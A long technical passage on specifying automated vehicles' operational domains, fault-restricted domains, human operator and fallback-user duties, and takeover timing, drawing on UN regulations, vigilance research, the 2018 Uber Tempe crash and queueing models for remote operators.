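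A car with no faults can change how it drives when its surroundings get worse. Brettin and colleagues describe a proposal by Koopman and colleagues to divide an ODD into many micro-ODDs, each with its own driving behaviour. On an icy road, for example, the car would switch to a micro-ODD in which it drives more slowly. The car must identify its current micro-ODD correctly, because driving on ice as if the road were dry is dangerous.

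A system needs a description of how its parts should behave if it is to notice its own faults. Fisher, Collins and colleagues call this a self-model in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*. If the self-model specifies 20 updates a second from a sensor and only 10 arrive, the system can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned, and then ignore it or inform the operator. A sensor that sends wrong data at the right rate, such as a camera with a dirty lens, is often harder to detect. Fog also blurs images, but dirt on the lens stays in the same part of the picture while the car moves, and engineers can test for that.

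The specification needs to define what the system may still do after it detects a fault. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposes that the vehicle adjust its ODD while driving to match its remaining capabilities. Colwell and colleagues call the result a restricted operational domain. If a sensor failure shortens the detection range, the vehicle may continue only in the part of its ODD where the shorter range is enough.

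*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes the architecture, in which health monitors report the state of the components. A manager program uses these reports to work out the current restrictions, a monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within them, and a supervisor selects the operating mode, which may be an emergency manoeuvre. These functions form a separate layer above the driving software. The paper argues that this layer isn't enough and that the vehicle should also be able to adapt its ordinary driving decisions to its remaining capabilities. For instance, a car with a weak left-hand sensor could stop overtaking long before anything had to intervene. Colwell's proof-of-concept implementation of the restricted domains shows that engineers can build such a system, but not how often it would choose the right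 restriction in traffic.

### Three faults in the motorway feature

The table shows restricted domains for the motorway feature, with invented figures. The car has a forward radar, a forward camera and a stored map, and its normal top speed is 110 km/h.

| Fault | How the car detects it | Conditions still allowed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost radar | No valid radar data for 0.2 seconds | Dry daylight; the camera can detect a stationary car at 90 m; at most 70 km/h; no further than the next exit | Continue slower |
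| Dirty camera | The same patch of the image stays blurred after two washes | None, because the radar cannot see lane markings | Stop: request a takeover, and halt the car if nobody responds |
| Stale map | No successful update for 24 hours | Normal weather and speed limits, but only on stretches where live traffic data shows no roadworks | Continue |

The 70 km/h figure comes from the formula used in the fog example. In normal driving, the feature requires a detection distance of 150 m and needs 109 m to stop from full speed, which leaves about 40 m in reserve. If the camera alone detects a stationary car at 90 m, keeping the same reserve leaves 50 m for stopping. At 72 km/h, or 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 0.5 × 20 + 20²/10 = 50 m.

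Driving slowly on a motorway is also hazardous, because lorries may come up behind at 90 km/h. The entry therefore lets the car drive only as far as the next exit. A specification that reduces the top speed after a fault should also set a lowest acceptable speed for the road. If the reduced top speed is below that minimum, the car has to stop driving on that road.

The date of the last update in the map entry shows how old the map is, but not whether the road has changed since. Even a map updated this morning can be wrong, so the feature should also compare the lane markings it detects with those on the map and treat a persistent mismatch as a fault.

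Faults can also coincide. If R(f) stands for the conditions still allowed after fault f, then when f and g occur together, the system should be allowed at most the conditions that both entries allow: R(f, g) ⊆ R(f) ∩ R(g). For a lost radar and a stale map, the full intersection is sensible: 70 km/h in dry daylight, on stretches without roadworks. But it can allow too much when one part stands in for another. If a car has two forward cameras and the entry for losing either one is "continue on the other one", the intersection lets the car continue after losing both. The author therefore has to examine combinations of this kind.

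Finally, each entry needs a condition for returning to normal. Without one, a camera that is almost clean enough could switch the feature on and off every few seconds. The entry might require a minute of clear images before the feature becomes available again.

### Using the ODD to choose backup hardware

The choice between continuing and stopping also affects what the manufacturer has to buy. A car that keeps driving after losing its radar needs other sensors good enough to drive with, while one that only has to stop can make do with less. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) uses the ODD at the design stage to calculate which components a Level 4 vehicle can do without. It builds on work such as that of Jiang and colleagues (2024), who linked runtime monitoring of the ODD to degraded driving.

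One imaginary vehicle has 18 components, eight of them sensors. It has to work in six urban settings, including rain and fog, and cope with 11 types of fault. For each fault, a policy specifies whether the vehicle continues in a degraded mode or only performs a stopping manoeuvre. It must retain at least 70% of its normal perception performance to continue, and at least 50% to stop.

The model gives each sensor a score q between 0 and 1 for each capability and combines the scores as 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃), and so on for further sensors. In fog, a camera scores 0.34 for detecting objects, a lidar (a laser scanner) 0.54 and a radar 0.68, and one of each together scores 0.90. Without the radar, the combined score falls to 0.70, about 77% of the full score, so by this measure the vehicle could continue. The formula is meant as a rule of thumb for diminishing returns, not as a probability.

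A second check tests whether the vehicle can still perceive enough in each direction. The reference vehicle passed the overall check but failed the directional one in six cases. The largest shortfall, 0.13 below the threshold, was in measuring the relative speed of objects in front in fog after a radar failure. Four of the 32 possible ways to assign "continue" or "stop" to five sensor faults made the vehicle pass without any change to its hardware. In one of these, the vehicle continued with a misaligned or dirty sensor but stopped after a camera, lidar or radar failure.

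Removing parts outright saved little, because the rear camera was the only component the vehicle could do without, and only under certain policies. Moving or merging sensors saved more. Partly merging the rear lidar's function into the front lidar gave the largest saving, 5.55% of the modelled lifetime cost.

Ferreira and Fallahi computed these results entirely from synthetic inputs. They chose the sensor scores, thresholds and costs to try out the method, and they warn against applying the savings to real vehicles. Their cost model also leaves out towing, interrupted journeys and idle vehicles, so it understates the cost of stopping. Whatever the figures, a policy of continuing after a fault can require hardware that a policy of stopping would not. In the motorway feature, "continue slower" after losing the radar commits the manufacturer to a camera that works at 90 m, so the specification's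 author should settle that entry before anybody orders the camera.

### The operational envelope of a ship

An autonomous ship also needs limits on wind, visibility and traffic, but people on board or ashore may still do part of the work. Rødseth and colleagues, as summarised by Brettin and colleagues, propose an operational envelope that starts from the ODD of road vehicles and adds the capabilities of the human operators and the fallbacks. ISO 34503, by contrast, leaves the role of the driver or dispatcher out of the ODD.

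A change in the operator's situation alone can take a system outside its operational envelope. For example, one person ashore might be supervising two other vessels as well as a ferry crossing a calm harbour in daylight. If one of the other vessels catches fire, the supervisor can no longer attend to the ferry, and it may be outside its operational envelope even though its surroundings are still well within its limits.

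The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, also uses the concept of an operational envelope in its code for autonomous ships. Anyone who cites the code in a specification should give the edition and check whether it is voluntary or binding for the ship.

Including the operator in the operating conditions makes it harder to forget that the system depends on one, but an entry such as "the supervisor is available" must pass the same test as an entry for rain. The ferry or the control room must be able to detect that the supervisor is about to become overloaded, perhaps by counting how many vessels have sent requests for help. A car specification that keeps the ODD and the driver's duties separate needs a cross-check between the two instead. The motorway feature's 150 m limit is based on a driver who can take over within a certain time, so if the permitted activities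 change from reading to sleeping, somebody has to review the limit too.

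## Writing the operator's duties

The motorway feature's draft specification has one line about the driver, which allows them to look away from the road but requires them to take over on request. Neither a driver who wants to watch a film with headphones on nor the engineer who designs the request can tell from that line whether the film and headphones are allowed, what the request will sound like, or how many seconds the driver will have to answer it.

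A complete entry states who the operator is, what they watch, what else they may do meanwhile, how fast they must respond, what information the system gives them and how many systems they supervise. Each duty, like "the driver stays awake", is an assumption about what people will do. It needs evidence that they usually will, and preferably a check that detects when they don't.

The entries for the motorway feature might read as follows. The details are invented, and the ten-second figure is a placeholder until takeover experiments provide a better one.

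| Question | Duty | Evidence needed beforehand | Check on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | A licensed driver who has completed a short introduction to the feature, belted into the driver's seat | Drivers still remember the introduction a month later | Driver profile, seat and belt sensors |
| Watches what? | Not the road, only the car's request | Drivers absorbed in a film notice the request | Camera confirms that the driver has looked up |
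| May do what? | Read or watch the car's own screen, but not sleep, leave the seat or wear headphones | Trials with each permitted activity | Camera tracks eyes and posture |
| How fast? | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel within 10 seconds | Trials with drivers of all ages, at night and after an hour of automated driving | Timer, gaze and grip sensors |
| Told what? | The reason for the request and the time left | Drivers can explain afterwards what the car wanted | Log of every message |
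| How many systems? | One car | None needed | None needed |

Trials alone will rarely be enough. Suppose 60 drivers take part and all respond in time. If one driver in 20 normally failed, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 drivers without a single failure. Volunteers on a test track also expect something to happen, unlike commuters on a routine drive. This is why the last column matters, and why the car needs a response for a driver who fails the check.

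### The roles in the rules

Vehicle rules now define several kinds of operator, and a specification can borrow from them. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 2 driver assistance. The driver remains responsible throughout, supervises the car and may do only what manual driving would allow. The regulation imposes its requirements on the car, which must check whether the driver is carrying out these duties. According to the introduction, it is not meant to impose requirements on drivers.

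Above 10 km/h, the car must ask the driver to look back at the road within 5 seconds of the driver looking away. If the driver doesn't respond, it must add a sound or vibration within 3 more seconds and tell the driver to take control within another 5. It must begin a safe stop no later than 10 seconds after adding the sound or vibration. A car that uses all the time allowed begins to stop 18 seconds after the driver looked away. At 110 km/h, it will have travelled 550 m by then.

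Looking at the instrument panel doesn't count as looking at the road, and a glance back at the road counts only if it lasts at least 200 milliseconds. If a driver lets the car reach the stopping response more than once, the car must disable the feature until the next start. The car must also inform the driver of its current mode, any limit it has reached or detected ahead, any fault, and any action the driver needs to take. Under the 2024 text, drivers are still expected to keep their hands on the wheel, and the clauses on hands-free driving are blank, so anyone specifying a hands-free feature has to work from a later version.

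The fallback user, a person in the vehicle who need not drive but must take over when asked, has a lighter job. The role comes from two parallel UN texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26). *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved both in June 2026. Neither yet binds a manufacturer directly. The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation 185 to governments as a draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. GTR 26 has no direct effect until a country writes it into national law.

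According to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary on the website NewlyPossible.org, the fallback user must be correctly seated, able to take over, and touching the steering control before the system finishes switching off. The last condition is useful in a specification because it turns part of an assumption about the user into a requirement the car can check. The car can keep driving until it senses a hand on the wheel, although this doesn't prove that the user has understood the traffic.

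The UN defines a fallback user as someone inside the vehicle, whereas SAE's J3016 also allows a remote one. China has used both definitions. A 2021 standard lets the person be inside or outside the vehicle, while a 2026 standard covers only a person inside. A specification that uses the term should therefore cite the document whose definition it follows.

The UN texts also cover features that need no fallback user. Nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, but somebody may still have to respond if a police officer orders the car to move. A British drafting proposal of April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lets a feature with a fallback user hand control to that person when this happens. It also lets manufacturers rely on remote intervention or allow the officer to drive. Removing the fallback user can therefore create a duty for a control room or for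 a police officer unfamiliar with the car. The regulation may not settle how the two kinds of feature differ in other respects. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a note dated the day after the proposal, the drafters recommend leaving out one explanation because it implied differences in fallback that the expert group had not fully explored.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a remote intervention operator for fully automated vehicles. The operator may switch the system on or off, request a safe stop, change the route, or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After a safe stop, the operator may also request that the vehicle move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h, but may not drive it. Manufacturers must document the conditions that trigger a request to the operator, which amounts to specifying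 a handback point for a single decision.

The European Commission's March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), does not change this definition. For automated valet parking, it adds that the operating manual must define every role needed for safe operation and designate the people responsible. Germany, by contrast, has been testing remote driving since December 2025, and *Automated Driving Roles* explains that the person at the controls is legally the driver. "Remote operator" could mean either the role in the EU definition or a remote driver, who needs a steering wheel and a very good data connection.

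| Role | Where | While the system is on | Must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Regulation 171) | Driver's seat | Watches the road and the system | Intervene whenever necessary, with or without a warning |
| Fallback user (Regulation 185, GTR 26) | In the vehicle, correctly seated | Need not drive | Take over when asked |
| None (features without a fallback user) | Not applicable | Occupants are passengers | Nothing |
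| Remote intervention operator (EU 2022/1426) | Outside the vehicle | May stop it, reroute it or confirm a proposed manoeuvre | Decide when asked, but never drive |

### How much to ask of users

Motorists' organisations have mostly argued for asking less of the person in the car. FIA Region I, which represents 111 motoring and touring clubs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, wants drivers to have enough lead time to resume driving. In its *Policy position on automation* (2020), it also asks the industry to design the interaction to prevent "a critical decrease of attention". In a separate statement, FIA Region I says that drivers at higher levels of automation expect to do other things and should not be liable for an accident or infringement.

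In comments to the US regulator on the draft GTR, the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2026) argues that an engaged system assumes the role of the driver and that regulators should evaluate it as one. It wants crash reports to record whether the system had asked somebody to intervene, whether it had remote assistance, and how many miles such systems drive in total. Without records of requests to intervene, a regulator can't see how often a manufacturer relies on its users.

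According to *Automated Driving Roles*, French law relieves the driver of specified responsibility for what the system does, but keeps the driver's obligation to take over. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, protects the user from offences arising from how the car drives itself and holds an authorised company responsible instead. These laws don't help drivers take over faster, but a company that can't blame the user has a stronger reason to find out whether the user can do what the specification expects.

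That evidence may remain scarce for a while, because carmakers are withdrawing the systems that use the fallback role. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its eyes-off system from the 7 Series this year. It also expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own system from the S-Class and EQS. Customers had paid €6,000 to €7,000 for features that were of limited use and regularly switched themselves off.

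### Why people are poor at watching

Under Regulation 171, the supervising driver must keep watching and step in if something goes wrong. The experimental evidence suggests that this may be the hardest duty in the table to perform, although it sounds like the easiest.

Norman Mackworth began studying the problem during the Second World War, after radar operators on long patrols had missed signals. In the test he published in 1948, a pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second. It made a double step twelve times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, and the watcher had to press a key each time. Watchers missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour of the two-hour session and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

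Watching a blank dial is duller than watching a motorway, so the percentages don't carry over to driving. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, used such findings in a more general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Even a highly motivated person, she wrote, cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Meanwhile, the operator loses skill through lack of practice. When the controller hands back control, something unusual has probably happened, and the operator needs more skill than before.

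Reliable automation can make this worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simple simulator in which they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. When the system missed a fault, the person had to catch it. People caught about 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People who only had to monitor the engine did not show this effect, so boredom can't be the whole explanation. People with other work seem to check a machine less when its reliability doesn't vary.

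In Endsley and Kiris (1995), participants made navigation decisions with an expert system's help, ranging from none to full automation, and then the system failed. Those who had only been overseeing it took longer over their next decisions and understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from working on the problem to receiving an answer. This out-of-the-loop problem also affects the fallback user, who begins each takeover without having followed the traffic.

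A camera that watches the driver's eyes would not necessarily help. Victor and colleagues (2018) put 76 people on a test track in cars with highly reliable but imperfect driver assistance. They told the drivers about its limits and reminded them, successfully, to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After about half an hour, the car failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it, so they would all have passed a check on their gaze. Many apparently expected the car to deal with the object. A test track with a staged obstacle probably encourages trust in the car, so the crash rate on real roads could be lower.

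In the introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE notes that driver monitoring cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement, and warns that the better the system is, the less closely a driver is likely to supervise it. Existing monitors don't always detect even physical inattention. In Insurance Journal (2022), Consumer Reports describes flaws in the driver monitoring of Tesla, BMW and Subaru, and cites research that people pay less attention to automated tasks even when they know the automation is imperfect.

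"The driver shall monitor the system" is therefore a weak basis for a safety case. A specification can strengthen it by giving the operator something to do. In a later simulator study, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned the engine task to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and the participants caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. A control room could likewise rotate its staff between monitoring and active work. For the motorway feature, it would be better not to depend on monitoring at all. The entry "not the road, only the car's request" removes that dependence, but the car then has to detect every limit and fault by itself.

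### A written duty in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat had a clear duty on paper to watch the road and take control when necessary, and company policy banned using a phone while driving.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she had spent roughly a third of the trip looking down, with a television programme streaming on her phone, and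 looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, but also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and for having no adequate way to counter their complacency. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator's face, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and added monitoring that raised an alert when the operator looked away.

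Uber had specified the operator's duty but supplied almost none of the information that belongs in the other columns of the motorway feature's table. It had no evidence that a person could watch a car that mostly drove well for hours on a familiar route, and its check on the operator worked only after the fact. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

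### Twenty vehicles and one operator

Several vehicles can also need the same remote operator at once, even when the operator has spare time on average. Suppose one operator looks after 20 driverless vehicles. Each needs help once every two hours on average, and each request takes three minutes to resolve. That makes ten requests and 30 minutes of work an hour. Since the operator is busy only half the time, a manager might conclude that there is room for more vehicles.

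Requests arrive at irregular intervals. The simplest model of a queue assumes that they arrive at random, that the time each one takes varies randomly around the average, and that the operator handles them in order. If requests arrive at a rate λ of ten an hour and the operator can handle μ = 20 an hour, the operator is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ = 0.5 of the time. Because arrivals are random, half of all requests arrive while the operator is busy and have to wait. The mean wait over all requests is ρ/(μ − λ) = 0.5/10 of an hour, or three minutes, so those that have to wait do so for six minutes on average.

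Suppose the specification requires the operator to answer within ten seconds. The probability that a request waits longer than a time t is ρe^(−(μ − λ)t), which is 0.49 for ten seconds, so almost half the requests miss the deadline however conscientious the operator is. If every request took exactly three minutes to handle, the mean wait would fall to a minute and a half, but half the requests would still have to wait. Real fleets may well do worse than the model, because fog or a power cut that darkens the traffic lights makes many vehicles send requests at once.

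The obvious remedy is to hire more operators and let them share the 20 vehicles. The same model gives these results:

| Operators | Requests that miss ten seconds | Share of time each operator is busy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.15% | 13% |

The fleet makes 240 requests a day, so even three operators would miss the deadline about three times a day, which is far too often if a late answer could kill somebody. They would also be idle for five-sixths of their shift, so staying alert would again be a problem.

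A better remedy is to make it safe for the vehicle to wait for an answer. Under the European rules, the remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre only while the vehicle stands still. The rules also allow a vehicle with both manual and fully automated modes to switch between them only at a standstill, so nobody has to take over at speed. The operator's duty can then be, for example, to answer 95% of requests from stopped vehicles within two minutes. In the model, one operator would need almost 14 minutes to answer 95% of requests, but two would need less than a minute and a half.

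A stopped vehicle can still block an ambulance, so the specification should also limit the queue: "While three or more requests are waiting, no further vehicle shall start a trip." Testers can check this with simulated requests. The company should also track how often vehicles send requests, because the calculation depends on a rate of one every two hours. If a software update doubled that rate, a single operator would have no spare time, and in the model the queue would grow without limit.

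### Leaving the rest to the human

Engineers often set the operator's duties by automating what they can and leaving the rest to a person. Bainbridge objected that this gives the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer couldn't think how to automate, often with little support for performing them. When duties are assigned this way, nobody has asked whether a person can do them, let alone at short notice and without practice.

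In fog, the motorway feature signals the driver to take over because its sensors have too short a range, but the driver may not see any further and has just spent an hour reading. If the car can still slow down safely, handing over control only passes the problem to somebody less prepared for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a related result, in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The same danger arises when somebody has to approve a software agent's actions one after another.

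Defenders of leftover duties can reply that some hazards leave no better option. After an accident, a police officer may wave traffic through a gap in the central barrier and along the wrong side of the motorway. Most drivers would understand the gesture at once, but the software might not, and stopping in a live lane would be dangerous. A rule that forbade every leftover duty would keep the car off the road until software could handle everything a police officer might do. Similarly, when the glucose sensor on an insulin pump fails, the pump loses its only measurement, but the wearer can prick a finger to take another.

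The reply is convincing in these cases because the person has an advantage over the machine and enough time to use it. The specification should state that advantage next to the duty. For the officer's gesture, the entry could be "the driver can interpret hand signals; the car shall be moving at walking pace or less before it hands over." On black ice the driver has no advantage, with no more grip than the car and less time to react. That hazard belongs in the operating conditions, as a temperature limit.

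## Choosing the handback point and the time it needs

The ten seconds the motorway driver had to respond were a placeholder, and the draft specification contained no justification for requesting a takeover at a detection distance of 150 m. To derive both figures, the author has to decide which events trigger a takeover request and how far ahead of the danger the system must begin requesting it.

### What can trigger a handback

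| Trigger | Example | What the system must detect | Usual notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit crossed | Fog has cut the detection distance below the permitted minimum | Its own detection distance | None |
| Limit foreseen | The motorway ends in 2 km | Its position on a map, or a roadside message | Minutes |
| Internal fault | The camera is still dirty after two washes | The fault, through self-checks | Seconds or none |
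| Low confidence | The camera and the map disagree about which lane is open | The disagreement | Seconds |
| Operator unavailable | The driver has fallen asleep | Eyes, posture, seat and belt | Seconds |
| Reserved decision | The inspection drone is about to close a gas valve | That the next action is on the reserved list | As long as the system can safely wait |

The first three triggers in the table come from the French traffic-code article reproduced in DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), an ecology ministry document. It also gives the legal definition of highly automated driving, which requires the system to be able to respond to any traffic hazard or failure during a manoeuvre within its ODD without asking anybody to take over. If a system is to meet this definition, its specification can't use a fault or low confidence as a handback trigger halfway through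 overtaking.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, adds triggers based on what the driver does. The car must ask the driver to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second or unbuckle the seat belt. It must also ask if they press a pedal firmly or switch on the indicator, presumably because these actions suggest that they want to drive. The regulation requires manufacturers to declare every type of situation in which their car will ask for a takeover.

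Neither text lists low confidence as a separate trigger, and it is the hardest one to write. "Request a takeover when confidence falls below 90%" means little unless the software is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90%. Somebody has to check that against recorded drives. A trigger based on a disagreement that a tester can stage is easier to verify: "If the camera and the map disagree about the number of open lanes for more than two seconds, the feature shall request a takeover."

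Unlike the other triggers, a reserved decision can arise when the system is working perfectly. The drone can hover beside the valve until the operator answers or its battery runs low. Reserved decisions are the most common trigger for software agents.

A crossed limit is the worst trigger for a handback, because the system is already in conditions it was not designed for when the handback starts. Choosing a handback point therefore mostly means predicting when the system will reach a limit, so that the handback can start before it does.

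### Working backwards from the last safe moment

The time budget runs from the handback request to the last moment when harm can still be avoided. In that time, the operator has to notice the alert, take over and get the situation under stable control. The system also needs time to detect the trigger before it makes the request.

If the system can stop by itself when nobody responds, a second sum has to fit into the same stretch of road. For a car travelling at v metres per second that takes t_d seconds to detect the limit, waits t_w seconds for the driver and then brakes at a m/s², the distance needed is:

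d = v(t_d + t_w) + v²/(2a)

Suppose detection takes 1 second and the car then waits 10 seconds before braking at 4 m/s². The wait and the braking rate follow Regulation 157, which sets 10 seconds as the shortest normal wait and 4 m/s² as the strongest braking the car should normally aim for. The last column gives the shortest forward detection range that the United Nations accepts for each top speed.

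| Speed | Detecting and waiting | Braking | Total | Minimum detection range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 183 m | 35 m | 218 m | 46 m |
| 110 km/h | 336 m | 117 m | 453 m | 110 m |
| 130 km/h | 397 m | 163 m | 560 m | 150 m |

At 130 km/h, the sequence has to begin about 560 m before the limit, and the request goes out a second later, with 524 m left. The car covers far more of that distance while waiting than while braking. The minimum detection ranges are much shorter because they only need to let the car stop for an obstacle. The 110 m for 110 km/h is almost exactly the stopping distance from the fog example. A car that meets the regulation's minimum may therefore be able to avoid a stationary lorry but unable to detect a limit early enough to hand over before reaching it.

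Better sensors give only limited help. If the car can see a limit 250 m ahead, the highest workable speed v satisfies 11v + v²/8 = 250, which gives 18.7 m/s, or about 67 km/h. To drive faster, the car needs earlier warning from a map or a roadside message, or it has to slow down while it waits for the operator to take over.

If the motorway feature brakes gently at 2 m/s² from 110 km/h as soon as it issues the request, the total distance falls from 453 m to about 250 m. But after ten seconds the car is travelling at only 38 km/h, which is dangerous if a lorry is coming up behind at 90 km/h. Whoever writes the specification has to weigh that risk against the danger ahead, and I expect the answer to differ between a closed lane and a patch of light rain.

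Early information gives the operator more options, and Vreeswijk and colleagues describe how these shrink as the limit approaches. Before departure, the driver can pick another route or leave later. On the road, the car can tell the driver several times how many minutes remain before they must take over. With only a few seconds left, the car may have to stop. The information also has to be current. Vreeswijk and colleagues note that visibility can change significantly within about a minute, and a car at 130 km/h covers more than 2 km in that time.

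A drawback of setting the limit at a fixed place is that every car of the same model will issue a takeover request at the same spot. Vreeswijk and colleagues mention a service from an earlier European project, TransAID, that spreads such takeovers over time and distance. They think it very unlikely that many cars would try to stop at the same time and place, since different systems have different limits, but this reasoning doesn't apply to many cars with identical software.

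### A limit that comes towards the car

Fog has no fixed position on the map, so the 150 m in the draft needs a different calculation. At 110 km/h the car needs 109 m to stop, so after the request the detection distance can shrink by only 41 m before the car is going too fast to stop within it. Detection and waiting take 11 seconds. The draft therefore works only if the detection distance shrinks by less than 3.7 m per second, or about 12 m for every 100 m travelled. In a fog bank where it drops from 300 m to 80 m over 300 m of road, it shrinks by about 22 m per second, which uses up the 41 m in less than two seconds.

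The requirement derived from the fog hazard at the start solves this problem. It states that the car must always be slow enough to stop within its current detection distance, so the car slows down as the fog thickens, whether or not the driver has looked up from the novel. Raising the threshold isn't enough, because the fog could always be thicker. Under this requirement, the handback request lets the journey continue at a sensible speed, and safety doesn't depend on the driver answering within ten seconds. The specification should require the system to keep itself safe in this way wherever it can.

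### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of takeovers from automated driving. The mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

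That average is a poor basis for writing "3 seconds" into a specification. Many of the experiments put an obstacle in front of the car, so they measured how fast people react when they have to. An average of means also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested takeovers without urgency. They had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without something to read, and let them take over at their own pace. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds without the reading and 6.1 seconds with it. The slowest driver took almost 26 seconds. That driver may have been able to act sooner, since nothing was about to happen, but drivers will be in much the same frame of mind when they receive a calm request before a planned limit.

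Drivers also need time after they take hold of the wheel. In a German simulator study by Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018), most distracted drivers switched off the automation within seven or eight seconds but took 12 to 15 seconds to first check the mirror and the speedometer. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Gold and colleagues (2013) compared warnings of five and seven seconds. With the shorter warning, drivers decided faster but generally made worse decisions, so a short takeover time can be a sign of a bad handback.

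The slowest drivers matter more than the average because a fleet makes so many takeover requests. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for response times, with a median of 4.5 seconds and a spread parameter of 0.5. These figures are invented but plausible. If the system waits ten seconds, nearly twice the mean of 5.1 seconds, 5.5% of drivers will still be too late, and one in a thousand will take longer than 21 seconds. If 10,000 cars each make one request a day, about 550 drivers a day will be too late.

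At 110 km/h, a car that waits 21 seconds instead of ten travels another 336 m. That distance is easy to allow for when the limit is the end of the motorway, but impossible when it is a sudden fault. The motorway feature's entry should therefore treat the two cases differently. For a limit on the map, the car can announce the takeover a minute ahead and make the formal request later. For a sudden limit, the car stops waiting after ten seconds, and the author must assume that the wait will regularly last that long.

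A driver who takes over just in time can reach the limit at full speed, although the car would have stopped before it if the driver had done nothing. In the example at 130 km/h, a driver who takes over at the end of the ten-second wait is 163 m from the limit, or 4.5 seconds away at constant speed. The car would reach the limit well before the first look in the mirror that Vogelpohl and colleagues observed. If the limit is dangerous to cross at speed, the time budget has to include stabilisation. Allowing 20 seconds for it after a takeover at ten seconds brings the total to 31 seconds, or about 1,120 m at 130 km/h, twice the distance the car needs to stop by itself.

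### The timing rules in Regulation 157

Regulation 157 came into force in January 2021 with a top speed of 60 km/h. The amended text of January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes during an emergency stop procedure. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Its rules on timing distinguish between causes:

| Event | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Ask early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond |
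| Unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather | Ask on detection |
| Failure that affects compliance with the regulation | Ask immediately on detection |
| 4 seconds after the request, at the latest | Escalate the warning and, if moving, add vibration or another signal the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds after the request, at the earliest | Begin the stopping manoeuvre |
| Severe failure of the system or vehicle | May begin the stopping manoeuvre at once |

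The rule for planned events amounts to the 560 m calculation, but for unplanned events there is no guarantee of enough distance. A car at 130 km/h that first detects roadworks at 150 m would cover 361 m during the ten-second wait. The regulation therefore keeps the system responsible while it waits. The car must keep driving, may slow down, and must still stop for a blocked lane.

The text sets a minimum wait of ten seconds but no maximum. A manufacturer whose trials show that a few drivers take much longer than most to take back control may have the car wait longer, provided it remains safe in the meantime.

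The rules on the driver's availability add more time. The car must count the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, have each confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver and must request a takeover within 15 seconds of starting the warning. If a driver falls asleep right after the last confirmation and the manufacturer uses every allowance, 55 seconds pass before the car can begin its stopping manoeuvre: 30 for the confirmation to expire, 15 for the warning and 10 for the request. At 130 km/h, the car travels almost 2 km in that time. When a fault occurs, the car may also be requesting a takeover from someone who has been asleep for half a minute.

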